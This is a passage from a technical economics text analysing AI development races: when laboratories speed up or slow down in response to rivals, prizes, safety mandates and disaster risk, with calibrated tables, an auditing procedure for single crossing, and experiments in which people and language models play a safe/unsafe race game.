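A laboratory speeds up in response to a faster rival when p is above p\* and slows down when p is below it. This holds for a small change in the rival's speed, provided that the laboratory's best research share lies strictly inside the allowed range and at a proper peak. For a large change, the modeller has to check that p stays on one side of p\* over the whole range of speeds being compared. To show that a laboratory speeds up, it is enough to check that p exceeds p\* at the laboratory's lowest speed and the rival's highest, where p is smallest.

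The table shows how much one month of lead adds to Πp + B, in per cent, at κ = 0.075.

| Chance of winning | 10% | 20% | 33% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No stake (B = 0) | 6.8 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 3.8 | 1.5 |
| Π = 3B | 1.6 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 2.3 | 1.1 |

Without a stake, the gain keeps growing as the chance of winning falls, so laboratories' speeds are strategic complements everywhere, meaning that a rival's higher speed raises a laboratory's own best speed. With Π = 3B, the gain peaks when the chance of winning is one third. If the stake is very large compared with the prize, Πp + B hardly changes with p, and the cutoff approaches ½, as it does with an additive cost.

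The cutoff can also be written as 1/(1 + √(1 + Π/B)). Identical laboratories each win with probability 1/N, which is above the cutoff when N − 1 is less than √(1 + Π/B). Squaring both sides gives Gan's condition for complements, Π/B > N(N − 2). Two identical laboratories always meet it. With three laboratories, the prize must be more than three times the stake, with four, more than eight times, and with five, more than fifteen times.

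Laboratories in the same race can react in opposite ways when a rival speeds up. Suppose Π = 3B and one laboratory is a year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other. The leader wins with probability 55 per cent, and each follower with probability 22 per cent. If one follower speeds up a little, the leader also speeds up, but the other follower slows down.

Gan's baseline, a symmetric race with three laboratories and Π = 3B, is exactly at the cutoff. A small change in one laboratory's speed has no first-order effect on the others, but a larger change in either direction moves them off the peak of G and gives them less reason to hurry. When one laboratory in the calibrated model cuts its research share from 50 per cent to 0.06 per cent, each rival's chance of winning rises to almost one half, and the rivals reduce their own research shares from 50 per cent to 35 per cent.

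Fudenberg and Koh give an example of a contest without a stake in their model with irreversible stopping. Each firm earns a share of a prize that grows with its own technology, and the shares follow a formula like Gan's. With the numbers behind the earlier ceiling of 3.47, a firm stops at a technology level of about 1.9 if its rival stays at zero, but continues to 3.47 if its rival has stopped there. Their theorem requires this pattern because they assume that profits are log-supermodular.

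In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, the rival's capability only multiplies the firm's profit, so it does not change the percentage gain from the firm's own progress. The rival matters through timing, because as long as it stays behind and advances at a steady speed, it shrinks later profits more than earlier ones, exactly as a higher discount rate would.

### Changes in the prize and the contest

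The prize has a simpler effect than a rival's speed. If a faster arrival raises the chance of winning from p to p′, it multiplies the last factor of the payoff by

(Πp′ + B)/(Πp + B)

This ratio rises with Π whenever B is positive. So if its rivals' speeds are fixed, a laboratory never slows down when the prize grows, and it strictly speeds up if its best research share is at a smooth interior peak. This result does not depend on the shape of H, the number of laboratories or who is ahead. A larger stake has the opposite effect to a larger prize. If B is zero, Π cancels and the size of the prize makes no difference.

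The calibrated equilibrium, in which all three laboratories respond, moves the same way:

| Prize | Research share | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Π = B | 8.4% | 48.7% |
| Π = 3B | 50% | 75% |
| Π = 9B | 95% (the maximum) | 81.4% |

A higher discount rate also always favours speed, because it increases the loss from each month of delay and has no other effect. The effect of a more decisive contest, with a higher κ, depends on how far ahead a laboratory is. If two laboratories are level and Π = 3B, doubling κ from 0.075 to 0.15 doubles the gain from another month of lead, from 2.25 to 4.5 per cent. If one is already two years ahead, the same change reduces its gain from 0.77 to 0.30 per cent, because it has almost won. In Gan's symmetric race nobody is ahead, so doubling κ raises research to the maximum.

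A more dangerous technology has no fixed effect on research speed either. Multiplying H by a constant slows a laboratory down only if H rises with research. Delay gives safety knowledge time to build up, but it also prolongs exposure to risky models. If safety knowledge did not accumulate, slower research would increase the total hazard in Gan's calibration, and neither racing laboratories nor a coordinated industry would choose to slow down.

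### The calibrated race

Gan's figures describe an illustrative scenario. Four of the inputs come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), a set of regulatory proposals from a forecasting group. It supposes, "for the sake of example", that there are three frontier companies and that a full-speed takeoff lasts a year and a half and carries a 75 per cent chance of an irreversible AI takeover. Risk limits enforced by outside assessors would cut this chance to around 40 per cent.

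Gan compares the race with a common rule, which sets one research share for every laboratory so as to maximise their joint payoff.

| | Research share | Takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Race with a prize unaffected by speed (κ = 0) | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

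To see where the gap comes from, let V be the reduction in total hazard from one more month of delay. A racing laboratory counts only V/N of it, since its own path makes up one Nth of the industry's hazard. Against this it sets the discount rate r and the lost chance of the prize, κ·G(1/N). Multiplying by N, an interior symmetric race must satisfy

V = N·r + κ(N − 1)·Π/(Π + NB)

With r at 0.25 per cent a month, the right side is 0.75 per cent for discounting and the uncounted hazard together, plus 7.5 per cent for the contest. Under the common rule, V only has to match r, because the same laboratories share the same prize however late they all arrive. Racing laboratories refuse a month of delay unless it cuts the total hazard by about 0.083, while a coordinated industry would accept the delay for a cut of 0.0025.

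The share of the danger attributed to the contest depends on whether the contest is removed before or after each laboratory is made to count all the hazard from its own research. Removing the contest first lowers the risk from 75 to 12 per cent, which closes 91 per cent of the gap to the common rule. If each laboratory instead counts all the hazard but still competes for the prize, the risk falls to 33 per cent, and removing the contest after that closes only 39 per cent of the original gap. Each force alone supports little research, because counting only one third of the hazard triples the weight of every private reason to hurry.

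If laboratories published all capability findings immediately, both forces would disappear. Every laboratory would work from the same frontier, so none could get ahead and p would stay at 1/N whatever any of them did. Their combined research would fall to the level of the common rule. In practice, laboratories publish late and keep some work private, which restores part of the incentive to race.

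### A safety requirement that speeds up the race

If a regulator makes every laboratory raise the share of compute it uses for safety from 5 to 25 per cent, research in the calibrated race rises from 50 to 75 per cent of compute, the most the requirement allows. The chance of catastrophe falls only from 75 to 53.6 per cent. By the same hazard formulas, the risk would have been about 46 per cent if the laboratories had kept research at 50 per cent. Under a common rule with the same safety share, the risk would be 4.1 per cent.

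The requirement does not change r, κ, Π or B, so a laboratory still wants the same hazard reduction in exchange for a month of delay. But more safety knowledge leaves less hazard to remove, so at a research share of 50 per cent each month of delay reduces the hazard by less, and the laboratories speed up.

More productive safety research does not always have this effect. At three quarters of the baseline rate of safety learning, the laboratories race at the 95 per cent maximum. At the baseline they choose 50 per cent, and at 1.25, 1.5 and 2 times the baseline they choose 61, 78 and 95 per cent. At a higher rate, each month of delay removes a larger fraction of the hazard ahead, but there is less hazard ahead to remove. The larger fraction matters more at low rates and the smaller total matters more at high rates, so better safety research first slows the race and then speeds it up. Risk falls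 throughout, from 89 per cent at the lowest of these rates to 44 per cent at the highest.

The AI Futures Project also proposes a 25 per cent minimum for safety research, but pairs it with a requirement that 70 per cent of compute serve outside customers, which leaves only 5 per cent for capability research. In Gan's model, if every developer puts 5 per cent of its compute into capability research, the risk is 40 per cent even without the extra safety compute. This cap on capability research removes the faster options, whereas a safety minimum alone leaves most of them open.

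Gan applies the same reasoning to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and outside audits but doesn't limit their speed. In the model, the accord can lower the risk by improving safety work, but it doesn't reduce a laboratory's gain from arriving earlier.

### What drives the figures

The race's 18 months and 75 per cent risk are inputs, not predictions. Gan assumes that racing laboratories put half their compute into research and then picks the κ that makes this an equilibrium. This assumption determines only the product of κ and the prize's share of total value, so a smaller prize with a more decisive contest would fit equally well. The model's output is the response to a change, such as the common rule.

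That response depends heavily on the risk of the full-speed takeoff. If that risk is 25 per cent instead of 75, the common rule lowers it to 3.8 per cent, and the contest explains 44 per cent of the gap instead of 65, averaged over the two orders of removal. Below a full-speed risk of about 12 per cent, no value of κ makes half of all compute the equilibrium share, because discounting and the uncounted hazard push research higher even without a contest.

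The 69-month takeoff also depends on safety knowledge building up over time. Half of the baseline learning requires no dedicated compute, so a laboratory that has almost stopped capability research still becomes safer every month. The model includes no hazard after the takeoff ends and no revenue from customers during it. The common rule also leaves out what customers lose by waiting and the harm a catastrophe would do to anyone outside the laboratories. Including the customers' losses would favour a shorter takeoff, while including the outside harm would favour a longer one wherever delay still reduces the hazard.

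Each laboratory also fixes its research share once, for the whole takeoff. It cannot race early and slow down near the end, or respond when a rival pulls ahead. In the calibration, three quarters of the full-speed hazard falls in the last three months. The cutoff p\* describes how a laboratory's best constant share depends on its rivals' constant shares, so a model with changing speeds would need its own test.

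## Races decided by random arrival times

In Gan's model, a laboratory's research share fixes its arrival date. In older models of patent races, that date is random. A firm that spends x has a yearly hazard rate of success h(x), and the first success ends the race. Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, found that each firm spends less when it has more rivals. Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, changed when firms pay for their research and found that each firm spends more when it has more rivals.

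Let H be the rivals' total hazard, r the discount rate and V the value of success at the moment it comes. The race is still open at date t with probability e^(−(h+H)t), so the expected discounted prize is

∫₀^∞ e^(−(r+h+H)t)·hV dt = hV/(r + h + H)

If the developer pays x per year until somebody succeeds, the same calculation gives an expected bill of x/(r + h + H). If it pays x once at the start, the bill is simply x. The two payoffs are therefore

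- running cost (Lee and Wilde): u = (hV − x)/(r + h + H)
- up-front cost (Loury): u = hV/(r + h + H) − x

The running-cost payoff better fits a laboratory that rents compute by the month, and the up-front payoff better fits one that has to build its data centres first.

In these models, a developer that has searched for three years is no nearer the goal than one that has just begun, so each developer can choose one level of effort for the whole race. Fudenberg and Koh contrast this single investment choice with later models in which firms observe and respond to each other's progress.

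### Paying as the race goes on

A faster rival never makes a developer with a running cost spend less, ties aside. Let N(x) = h(x)V − x, the expected prize per year minus the spending per year. An effort with a negative N is worse than spending nothing, whatever the rivals do, so the developer can ignore it. Let x′ > x be two of the remaining efforts, and assume only that more spending never lowers the hazard.

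1. Suppose x′ is at least as good as x at H. Its payoff is at least as high and its denominator is at least as large, and neither payoff is negative, so N(x′) ≥ N(x).
2. Multiplying out the denominators, x′ is at least as good as x exactly when N(x′)·[r + H + h(x)] ≥ N(x)·[r + H + h(x′)]. Raising H by δ increases the left side minus the right side by δ·[N(x′) − N(x)], which step 1 shows is not negative. So x′ stays at least as good, and it stays strictly better if it was strictly better before.

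That is single crossing, and it holds even if h has jumps or increasing returns. For a smooth h, the first-order condition shows the reason:

(slope of h)·(V − u) = 1

A developer that succeeds gains V but gives up u, the value of still being in the race. A faster rival lowers u, which raises the net gain from success, V − u.

Lee and Wilde also include a fixed cost of entering, which can undo the result for a developer that has not yet entered. With h = √x, V = 1 and r = 0.1, racing is worth 0.42 before the entry cost when H = 0.1, and 0.24 when H = 0.5. If entry costs 0.3, the developer enters against the slow rival but not the fast one.

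### Paying at the start

With an up-front cost, the slope of the payoff in x is h_x·V·(r + H)/(r + h + H)² − 1, where h_x is the slope of h. Differentiating with respect to H gives

u_xH = h_x·V·(h − r − H)/(r + h + H)³

so the cross effect has the sign of h − r − H. A faster rival encourages effort only if the developer's own hazard exceeds the discount rate and all its rivals' hazards put together. Everyone except such a dominant developer slows down. This is the rule for a contest with an additive cost, where the cutoff was a winning chance of one half, except that discounting now counts as an extra rival.

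For a jump between two efforts with hazards h₁ < h₂, the gain before the cost is

V·(r + H)·(h₂ − h₁)/[(r + H + h₁)(r + H + h₂)]

This gain rises with H as long as (r + H)² is below h₁h₂, and falls after that. If r + H is at least as large as any hazard the developer could reach, the gain from every increase in effort shrinks as H grows, so a faster rival never leads the developer to raise its effort, whatever the shape of h.

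The table gives the developer's chosen hazard for the same numbers as before.

| Rivals' total hazard H | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running cost | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Up-front cost | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

The difference arises because a shorter race reduces running costs but not up-front costs. At any given effort, a faster rival cuts the expected prize and the expected running cost by the same percentage. A developer that pays up front faces the same cost for a smaller expected prize.

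In a race between identical developers, each faces at least one rival as fast as itself, so h is always below r + H. Loury concludes that each firm spends less as the number of firms grows. The first success still comes sooner, provided that an increase by one firm provokes only a small cut by the others. In Lee and Wilde's version each firm spends more, which brings success forward further. The equilibria for h = √x, V = 1 and r = 0.1 show both patterns:

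| Identical developers | 2 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard of each, running cost | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Hazard of each, up-front cost | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| Expected years to first success, running cost | 1.39 | 0.82 | 0.45 |
| Expected years to first success, up-front cost | 1.43 | 1.03 | 0.73 |

Both payoffs give the same answer to whether more competitors leave less time for safety work, but they imply different behaviour by any one developer.

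### What a rival's success is worth

Both payoffs so far give the developer nothing when a rival wins. Let L be the value of that outcome. The running-cost payoff becomes (hV + HL − x)/(r + h + H), and subtracting the constant L leaves

u − L = [h(V − L) − x − rL]/(r + h + H)

The numerator, M(x), does not contain H, so whether racing is worth more or less than L depends on the developer's own technology and values, not on how fast its rivals are.

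If racing is worth more than L, M is positive at some effort levels, and the best effort is one of them. The earlier proof applies with M in place of N, so effort rises with H.

**If racing is worth less than L**, every effort has a negative M. Suppose a higher effort x′ is no better than x at H. Then u − L is negative at x′ and no higher than at x, and the denominator is at least as large, so M(x′) ≤ M(x). Raising H by δ changes the comparison by δ·[M(x′) − M(x)], which cannot improve x′ relative to x. A lower effort that is at least as good stays at least as good, so effort falls as H rises, ties aside.

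If the best effort has an M of zero, it stays best at every H. This happens when L equals the value of racing with no rival, which is the maximum of (hV − x)/(r + h). Release timing reversed at the same kind of point.

With h = √x and V = 1, the chosen hazard is √(R² + R − HL) − R, where R = r + H. At r = 0.1 the switch is near L = 0.54:

| Rivals' total hazard H | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | Very large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
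| L = 0 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| L = 0.54 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| L = 0.8 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

At L = 0.8 the developer still prefers its own success, worth 1, to the rival's, but it also prefers the rival's success to more racing. When H rises from 0.1 to 0.5, the value of being in the race rises from 0.60 to 0.70, and the extra gain from winning falls from 0.40 to 0.30.

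At the two ends of each row, the developer compares success with different alternatives. Without a rival, the alternative is carrying on alone. Against a very fast rival, the race is about to end, so the alternative is losing, and effort depends on V − L. In *Strategic R&D Policy*, Beath, Katsoulacos and Ulph (1989) extend Lee and Wilde's model to a two-firm race and trace its outcome to two similar forces, the "profit incentive" and the "competitive threat". As the rival gets faster, the comparison with losing matters more, which raises effort only when losing is worse than carrying on alone.

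Licensing can make losing the better alternative. Gans and Stern (2000), in *Incumbency and R&D Incentives*, study an established firm that can license a successful entrant's technology or buy the entrant. When the firm expects a low enough fee, which means a high L in the notation used here, it treats the entrant's research as a substitute for its own. They contrast this with patent races without licensing, where rivals' efforts are complements.

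With an up-front cost, a positive L only makes it harder for a rival to increase the developer's effort. The developer's hazard must now exceed H + r(V + L)/(V − L), which is H + 0.9 when V = 1, L = 0.8 and r = 0.1.

Rivals can also differ in what their success is worth to the developer. The same algebra, applied to one rival at a time, shows that the developer speeds up in response to a rival whose success is worth less to it than racing, and slows down if that success is worth more. For example, a developer facing one rival with a hazard of 0.5 and L = 0 chooses a hazard of 0.38. Adding a second such rival would raise this to 0.42. Adding instead a careful public project with the same hazard as the rival, whose success is worth 0.6 to the developer, would lower it to 0.32.

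### Disaster risk inside V and L

A disaster changes the value of both endings. Let D be the chance that the developer's own system causes one, and D_R the chance that a rival's does. A disaster costs the developer d whoever causes it. If a safe win is worth W and a safe loss nothing, then

V = (1 − D)·W − D·d and L = −D_R·d

Tan describes races of this type, with a shared catastrophe and a substantial prize for the winner alone. L is negative as long as rivals carry some risk. A developer that spends nothing does better than L because the loss might come later. Racing is therefore always worth more than L, and with a running cost, a faster rival never leads the developer to reduce its effort.

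The developer may race even when V is negative. Let W = d = 1, D = D_R = 0.6, h = √x and r = 0.1, so that V = −0.2 and L = −0.6. Without a rival, the developer would spend nothing. Against a rival with a hazard of 0.5, staying out is worth −0.50, while racing with a hazard of 0.13 is worth −0.47. The developer races whenever the rival's hazard is above 0.05.

Whether a worse disaster slows the developer depends on how dangerous it thinks its rivals are. Each extra unit of d lowers the payoff by

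(D·h + D_R·H)/(r + h + H)

This loss rises with the developer's hazard if D·(r + H) > D_R·H, and falls if the inequality is reversed. A larger d therefore discourages effort when all developers are equally dangerous, because success by any of them brings the danger forward. It encourages effort when the rival is more than 1 + r/H times as likely to cause a disaster. At r = 0.1 and H = 0.5 that factor is only 1.2, so a developer that thinks it is slightly more careful than its rival can respond to a graver danger by speeding up.

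A liability payment that falls only on the developer that causes the disaster has a simpler effect, because it lowers V without changing L. Since h/(r + h + H) rises with h, a lower V reduces the gain from every increase in effort, so the developer never speeds up. Tan argues that well-designed private liability can deter unsafe deployment even when the risk is existential. A leader that doesn't know the odds of the possible outcomes cannot reliably discount the existential risk. Deterring uncertified deployment then makes both existential and smaller disasters less likely, because both stem from the same failure of alignment.

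### Dividing fixed resources between speed and safety

So far the developer's spending has not affected D. It does when firms divide fixed resources between speed and safety, as in the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. In their model, extra resources always make general AI arrive sooner, but their effect on the risk of doom once it arrives changes sign at a critical market size. Above that size, firms race at a negative expected value.

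In an article from the University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026), the economist Wioletta Dziuda says that firms race even when the expected value is negative because a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". The article also indicates how the effect of extra resources on safety changes sign. When there are few firms, extra resources can make the race safer, because each firm can increase both its safety and its speed.

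The abstract and the article state these results without the payoff behind them, so that payoff remains untested against single crossing. A simpler payoff with the same ingredients passes the test and reproduces the pattern. Suppose each of n firms has K units of resources and puts a share z into speed. Its hazard is Kz, and if it succeeds it causes a disaster with probability z. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 0, and a disaster costs every firm 1. If the rivals all put a share z_R into speed, the payoff is

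u = [Kz(1 − 2z) − H·z_R]/(r + Kz + H)

A rival's success is worth L = −z_R to this firm, which cannot change L. The numerator of u − L again does not depend on H, and racing is again worth more than L, so the earlier proof still applies: faster rivals never reduce the share of resources the firm puts into speed. Less careful rivals never reduce it either, because they lower L. A rival that moves resources from safety to speed becomes both faster and less careful, so the firm also moves resources from safety to speed. By the same reasoning, a rival's binding promise to go slower and take more care makes the firm more careful too. UChicago Harris reports the same result for the full model.

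The effect of resources takes one more step. Dividing the top and bottom of u by K leaves r/K as the only place where K appears, once each rival's hazard is written as K times its share. Doubling every firm's resources is therefore the same as halving the discount rate. Since r/K appears only in the denominator, the two cases of the earlier proof apply with L set to zero. More resources reduce the speed share if u is positive and increase it if u is negative. The firms' reactions to one another reinforce this. At r = 0.1, the risk of disaster once somebody succeeds is:

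| Number of firms | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K = 0.1 | 23.9% | 25% | 26.7% | 29.1% |
| K = 1 | 21.4% | 25% | 28.2% | 30.8% |

The critical size in this example is three firms. With two, each expects to gain from the race, and discounting makes it impatient. Greater resources bring success closer, so taking a little more care delays it by less. With five, each would rather that nobody succeeded, and going slowly also appeals because it postpones a bad ending. Greater resources shorten that delay, so the firms shift towards speed. Still, none of the five gains by leaving. At K = 1, each firm's payoff is −0.13 from racing and would be −0.26 if it dropped out while the others continued.

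Raising K shortens the expected wait for arrival on both sides of the critical size. An increase from 0.1 to 1 cuts the wait from 21 years to 2.3 years with two firms, and from 3.4 years to about four months with ten.

A limit on computing power thus always delays success, but it lowers the risk of disaster given success only when the race has many competitors. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they can pursue both safety and new capabilities.

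## Auditing a claimed direction

A claim that a policy will slow developers down or make them take more care usually rests on a payoff defined in a paper's appendix or code. A reader can judge the claim by computing that payoff at a few choices and parameter values and seeing whether the direction follows.

### The grid procedure

1. List the developer's choices in the order that the claim uses, and parameter values that cover everything the policy might do. Hold rivals' choices fixed.
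2. Compute the payoff for every combination.
3. For every pair of choices, subtract the payoff of the lower choice from that of the higher one at each parameter value, and note the sign. Single crossing holds on the grid if, from each parameter value to the next, no plus turns into a zero or a minus and no zero turns into a minus.
4. Return to each pair that failed, at the parameter value just before the sign dropped. If some choice between the two has a higher payoff there than the higher choice, interval dominance doesn't restrict the pair, so the failure doesn't count against it.

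Step 3 amounts to offering the developer every possible menu of two options. *Another characterization of quasisupermodularity* (Kukushkin, 2009) shows that this is enough to establish single crossing.

Comparing neighbouring parameter values is enough, because if the sign of a gain never drops from one value to the next, it never drops over a longer distance. The same holds for interval dominance. But comparing only neighbouring choices can miss a violation. For example, suppose that as the parameter rises, the gain from slow to medium goes from 3 to 1, while the gain from medium to fast stays at −2. Both steps pass because neither gain changes sign, yet the gain from slow to fast goes from 1 to −1. Bhatt (2025), in *Uncertainty, Single Crossing Property, and Stochastic Choice Data*, builds payoffs from such steps and has to add signed-ratio restrictions so that longer jumps also satisfy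 single crossing.

For the earlier table of testing times, with the rival's slowness as the parameter, the procedure gives:

| Change in planned testing | Fast rival | Slow rival | Single crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None to 1 month | +7.87 | +9.75 | holds |
| None to 3 months | +3.27 | −1.11 | fails |
| None to 6 months | +5.35 | +13.28 | holds |
| 1 to 3 months | −4.60 | −10.86 | holds |
| 1 to 6 months | −2.52 | +3.53 | holds |
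| 3 to 6 months | +2.08 | +14.39 | holds |

Only the jump from none to three months needs further checking. As shown earlier, interval dominance doesn't restrict that pair, so the table satisfies the condition.

If the developer sets two things at once, the auditor also has to check quasisupermodularity at each parameter value. Without it, the best plan may not rise even if every increase in the plan passes step 3.

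### What a grid cannot prove

If a pair fails single crossing on a grid, it fails in the model too, because the comparison involves only those two choices. A pass covers only the values on the grid. Take the earlier contest with a prize of 16, in which each unit of speed costs 1, and compare a speed of 4 with a speed of 3:

| Rival's speed | 1 | 4 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from the higher speed | −0.20 | +0.14 | −0.08 |

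An auditor who tried only rival speeds of 1 and 9 would find a minus both times and wrongly pass the pair, which fails in the middle column.

A bound on how quickly the gain can change settles its sign in some of these gaps. Suppose the gain changes by at most K per unit of the parameter and has the same sign at two neighbouring values a distance h apart. It keeps that sign in between if its absolute values at the two points add up to more than K·h. Here K is about 0.44 and h is 8, so K·h is about 3.5, but the absolute values at 1 and 9 add up to less than 0.3. The bound therefore doesn't rule out a sign change, and the auditor has to check values in between. Close to a crossing, no grid is fine enough, and the auditor needs an argument about the formula, such as the log test or the derivative test.

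A coarse grid can also make interval dominance appear to fail when it holds. If the testing example left out the one-month column, no choice on the grid between none and three months would beat three months, so that pair would count as a failure. Adding choices between the two shows whether the failure is real. If the payoffs come from simulation, the auditor should treat the sign of any gain smaller than the simulation error as unknown.

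### How claims go wrong

The order on the choices may not match the policy question, and a proof that begins by reversing a variable is one sign of this. Roy and Sabarwal (2010), in *Monotone Comparative Statics for Games With Strategic Substitutes*, discuss two firms that each produce less when the other produces more. Reversing the order of one firm's output makes the standard theory of complements apply. But "higher" then means that one firm produces more and the other less, which doesn't help a government that wants to know whether a subsidy raises both outputs. The reversal can also break single crossing between a firm's choice and the subsidy. Restating the conclusion in the original variables shows the mismatch.

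A claim may also pass the test on only part of the parameter's range. Phrases such as "near the equilibrium" are a warning when the policy would move the parameter a long way. In the contest above, a study that tried rival speeds only up to 4 would miss the point where a faster rival starts to slow the developer down. The auditor should compare the range the modeller tested with the range over which the policy will move the parameter.

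Some claimed directions hold only for the parameter values chosen, not for the model in general. The usual sign is a table of solved cases with no proof, followed by a conclusion that doesn't mention those values. A reader can test such a result by changing each input until the direction flips, then judging whether the value at which it flips is plausible. In the earlier release-timing example, a paper that set the value of losing to zero would find only that a faster rival shortens testing, and would miss the reversal at higher values.

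Disaster risk can move in a different direction from the developer's choice, because it depends on that choice and often on the policy directly. Treating the two directions as the same is the most tempting error, and it is visible when a conclusion is about safety but the results cover only speed, research or spending. Risk falls if both effects lower it, but if they conflict, the answer depends on their sizes, which no ordinal test measures. In Jensen and colleagues' model, developers can buy less safety compute and still become safer, and in Gan's, laboratories race faster under a safety requirement while the risk falls. To check the direction of risk, the auditor can add a row to the grid with the chance of disaster at the best choice for each parameter value.

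### What rivals' reactions add

Suppose two developers choose speeds, and each has the payoff

a·x − 0.5·x·y − x²/2

where x is its own speed, y is its rival's, and a is the return to speed. The best responses are

x₁ = a₁ − 0.5x₂ and x₂ = a₂ − 0.5x₁

With a₁ = a₂ = 3, both developers choose a speed of 2. Each developer's payoff has increasing differences in the developer's own speed and own a, so it passes the grid test whatever the rival does.

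Now a subsidy raises a₁ by 1.5 and a₂ by 0.3. If each developer expected the other to stay at 2, they would choose 3.5 and 2.3. But the first developer's increase gives the second a reason to slow down, and this outweighs the second's small subsidy. In the new equilibrium the speeds are 3.8 and 1.4, so the second developer slows down even though the subsidy encourages both to speed up.

Roy and Sabarwal give a check that doesn't require solving for the new equilibrium. The first step is to compute each developer's best response to the old speeds under the new policy. The second is to compute each one's best response to those responses, again under the new policy. If neither developer is below its old speed after the second step, and best responses are continuous, there is a new equilibrium in which neither is slower. Here the second step gives 3.35 and 1.55, so the second developer fails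 the check. It would have passed with a subsidy of at least 0.75, half the first developer's.

In one example, two firms with the same constant unit cost face a linear demand curve and split a subsidy on output. If each firm gets at least a third of the subsidy, neither firm's output falls. Otherwise, the output of the firm with the smaller share falls. In a model calibrated to a 60–40 split, both outputs rise, but with a 70–30 split the second firm's output falls.

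When rivals' speeds are strategic complements, their reactions reinforce the direct effect of a parameter change. The game then has a highest and a lowest equilibrium, and neither falls when a parameter raises everyone's best response. *Strategic complementarity in games* (2024), a survey, contrasts the order-based methods behind such results with classical convex analysis. Shannon and Milgrom's version of the result is also ordinal and needs only quasisupermodularity and single crossing, along with standard conditions that guarantee best responses exist. The result doesn't cover equilibria between the two extremes, which can move the other way. It also doesn't rule out a jump from the highest equilibrium to the lowest when the policy changes.

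### How people play the race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026) reports an experiment on how people behave in a race. Participants recruited online played in pairs for at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. Unsafe development earned more in every round and moved a player ahead faster. But a player who won or tied could lose everything in a setback. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a cap of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. Of 471 recruits, 340 finished, and the main analysis covers 2,888 decisions in 172 pairs.

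The data supported neither preregistered hypothesis. Players chose Unsafe 55.8 per cent of the time under the 60 per cent cap and 56.4 per cent under the 90 per cent cap, and their choices among gambles before the race didn't predict how they played. Under the 10 per cent cap, which the researchers added later, players chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time.

The result in the title comes from an exploratory analysis. After both players chose Safe, each step a player was behind raised their odds of choosing Unsafe next by about a third (p = 0.048). Without a control for the player's first move, the estimate is smaller and no longer significant (p = 0.11). After the player chose Unsafe and the opponent chose Safe, the estimated effect reverses, with each step ahead raising the odds by almost a fifth. The finding that people take more risks when behind therefore holds only after some combinations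 of previous choices.

The response to the opponent was more robust. When the race was about level and players had just chosen Safe, their odds of choosing Unsafe next were roughly 80 per cent higher if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe.

The grid procedure also works on the experiment's own payoff. Take a player in round ten who treats it as the last round, has chosen Unsafe in eight of the nine rounds so far, and expects the opponent to choose Safe. The rules of the game give these gains in expected earnings from choosing Unsafe instead of Safe:

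| Cap on setback risk | Half a step ahead | Level | Half a step behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +0.1 | +46.1 | +45.2 |
| 60% | −6.5 | +19.6 | +14.1 |
| 90% | −10.4 | +3.6 | −4.5 |

With the distance behind as the parameter, the first two rows satisfy single crossing and the last does not. Under the 90 per cent cap, this player does best by choosing Safe when ahead, Unsafe when level and Safe when behind. A player who is behind and chooses Safe loses the race but is certain to keep its earnings from the earlier rounds. If it caught up to a tie, it would have an 81 per cent chance of losing those earnings. So even a player who cared only about expected earnings would not always take more risks after falling behind.

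### How language models play it

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) ran the same game that August with seven language models and compared 420 model trajectories, 60 per model, with 340 human ones. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time, while the models ranged from 17 per cent (GPT-5-nano) to 83 per cent (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite). The direction of the response to a higher cap also varied by model. As the cap rose, Gemini 3 Flash's share of Unsafe moves fell from 100 to 72 to 54 per cent, while GPT-5.4-nano's went from 58 to 50 and back up to 57.

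In races with three to five players, the effect of position depended on the prompt. With no added persona, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20 per cent of the time when leading and 33 per cent when last. When the prompt gave it a strong appetite for risk, it chose Unsafe 63 per cent of the time when leading and 50 per cent when last. Pham and colleagues think selection explains this reversal. Unsafe moves carry a player forward, so the leaders include many players who were already choosing Unsafe. The human estimates have the same problem, because participants' earlier choices determined who was behind.

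It is also unclear how well the models followed the game. Pham and colleagues examined another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but updated the state of the race correctly in only 22 per cent of cases and calculated expected payoffs correctly in 17 per cent. If a player can't calculate payoffs, its choices are weak evidence about whether those payoffs satisfy single crossing.

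### Testing single crossing on choice data

Economists can sometimes test for single crossing without knowing the payoff. Bhatt notes that if a developer knows the parameter and always has the same options, the only observable consequence of single crossing is that the developer's choices rise with the parameter. A finite set of observations also cannot distinguish single crossing from interval dominance. *A revealed preference theory of monotone choice and strategic complementarity* (Lazzati, Quah and Shirai, 2017) develops tests for both conditions that require repeated observations of the same decision maker or group, and versions for data on many different decision makers or groups.

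Bhatt's own test allows for private information. Suppose developers choose how long to test a system after seeing internal evidence about its danger. An analyst never sees that evidence but later learns how dangerous each system was. The analyst also knows how common each level of danger is and the share of developers that chose each length of test at each level:

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
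| Mild danger | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Severe danger, case A | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Severe danger, case B | 20% | 50% | 30% |

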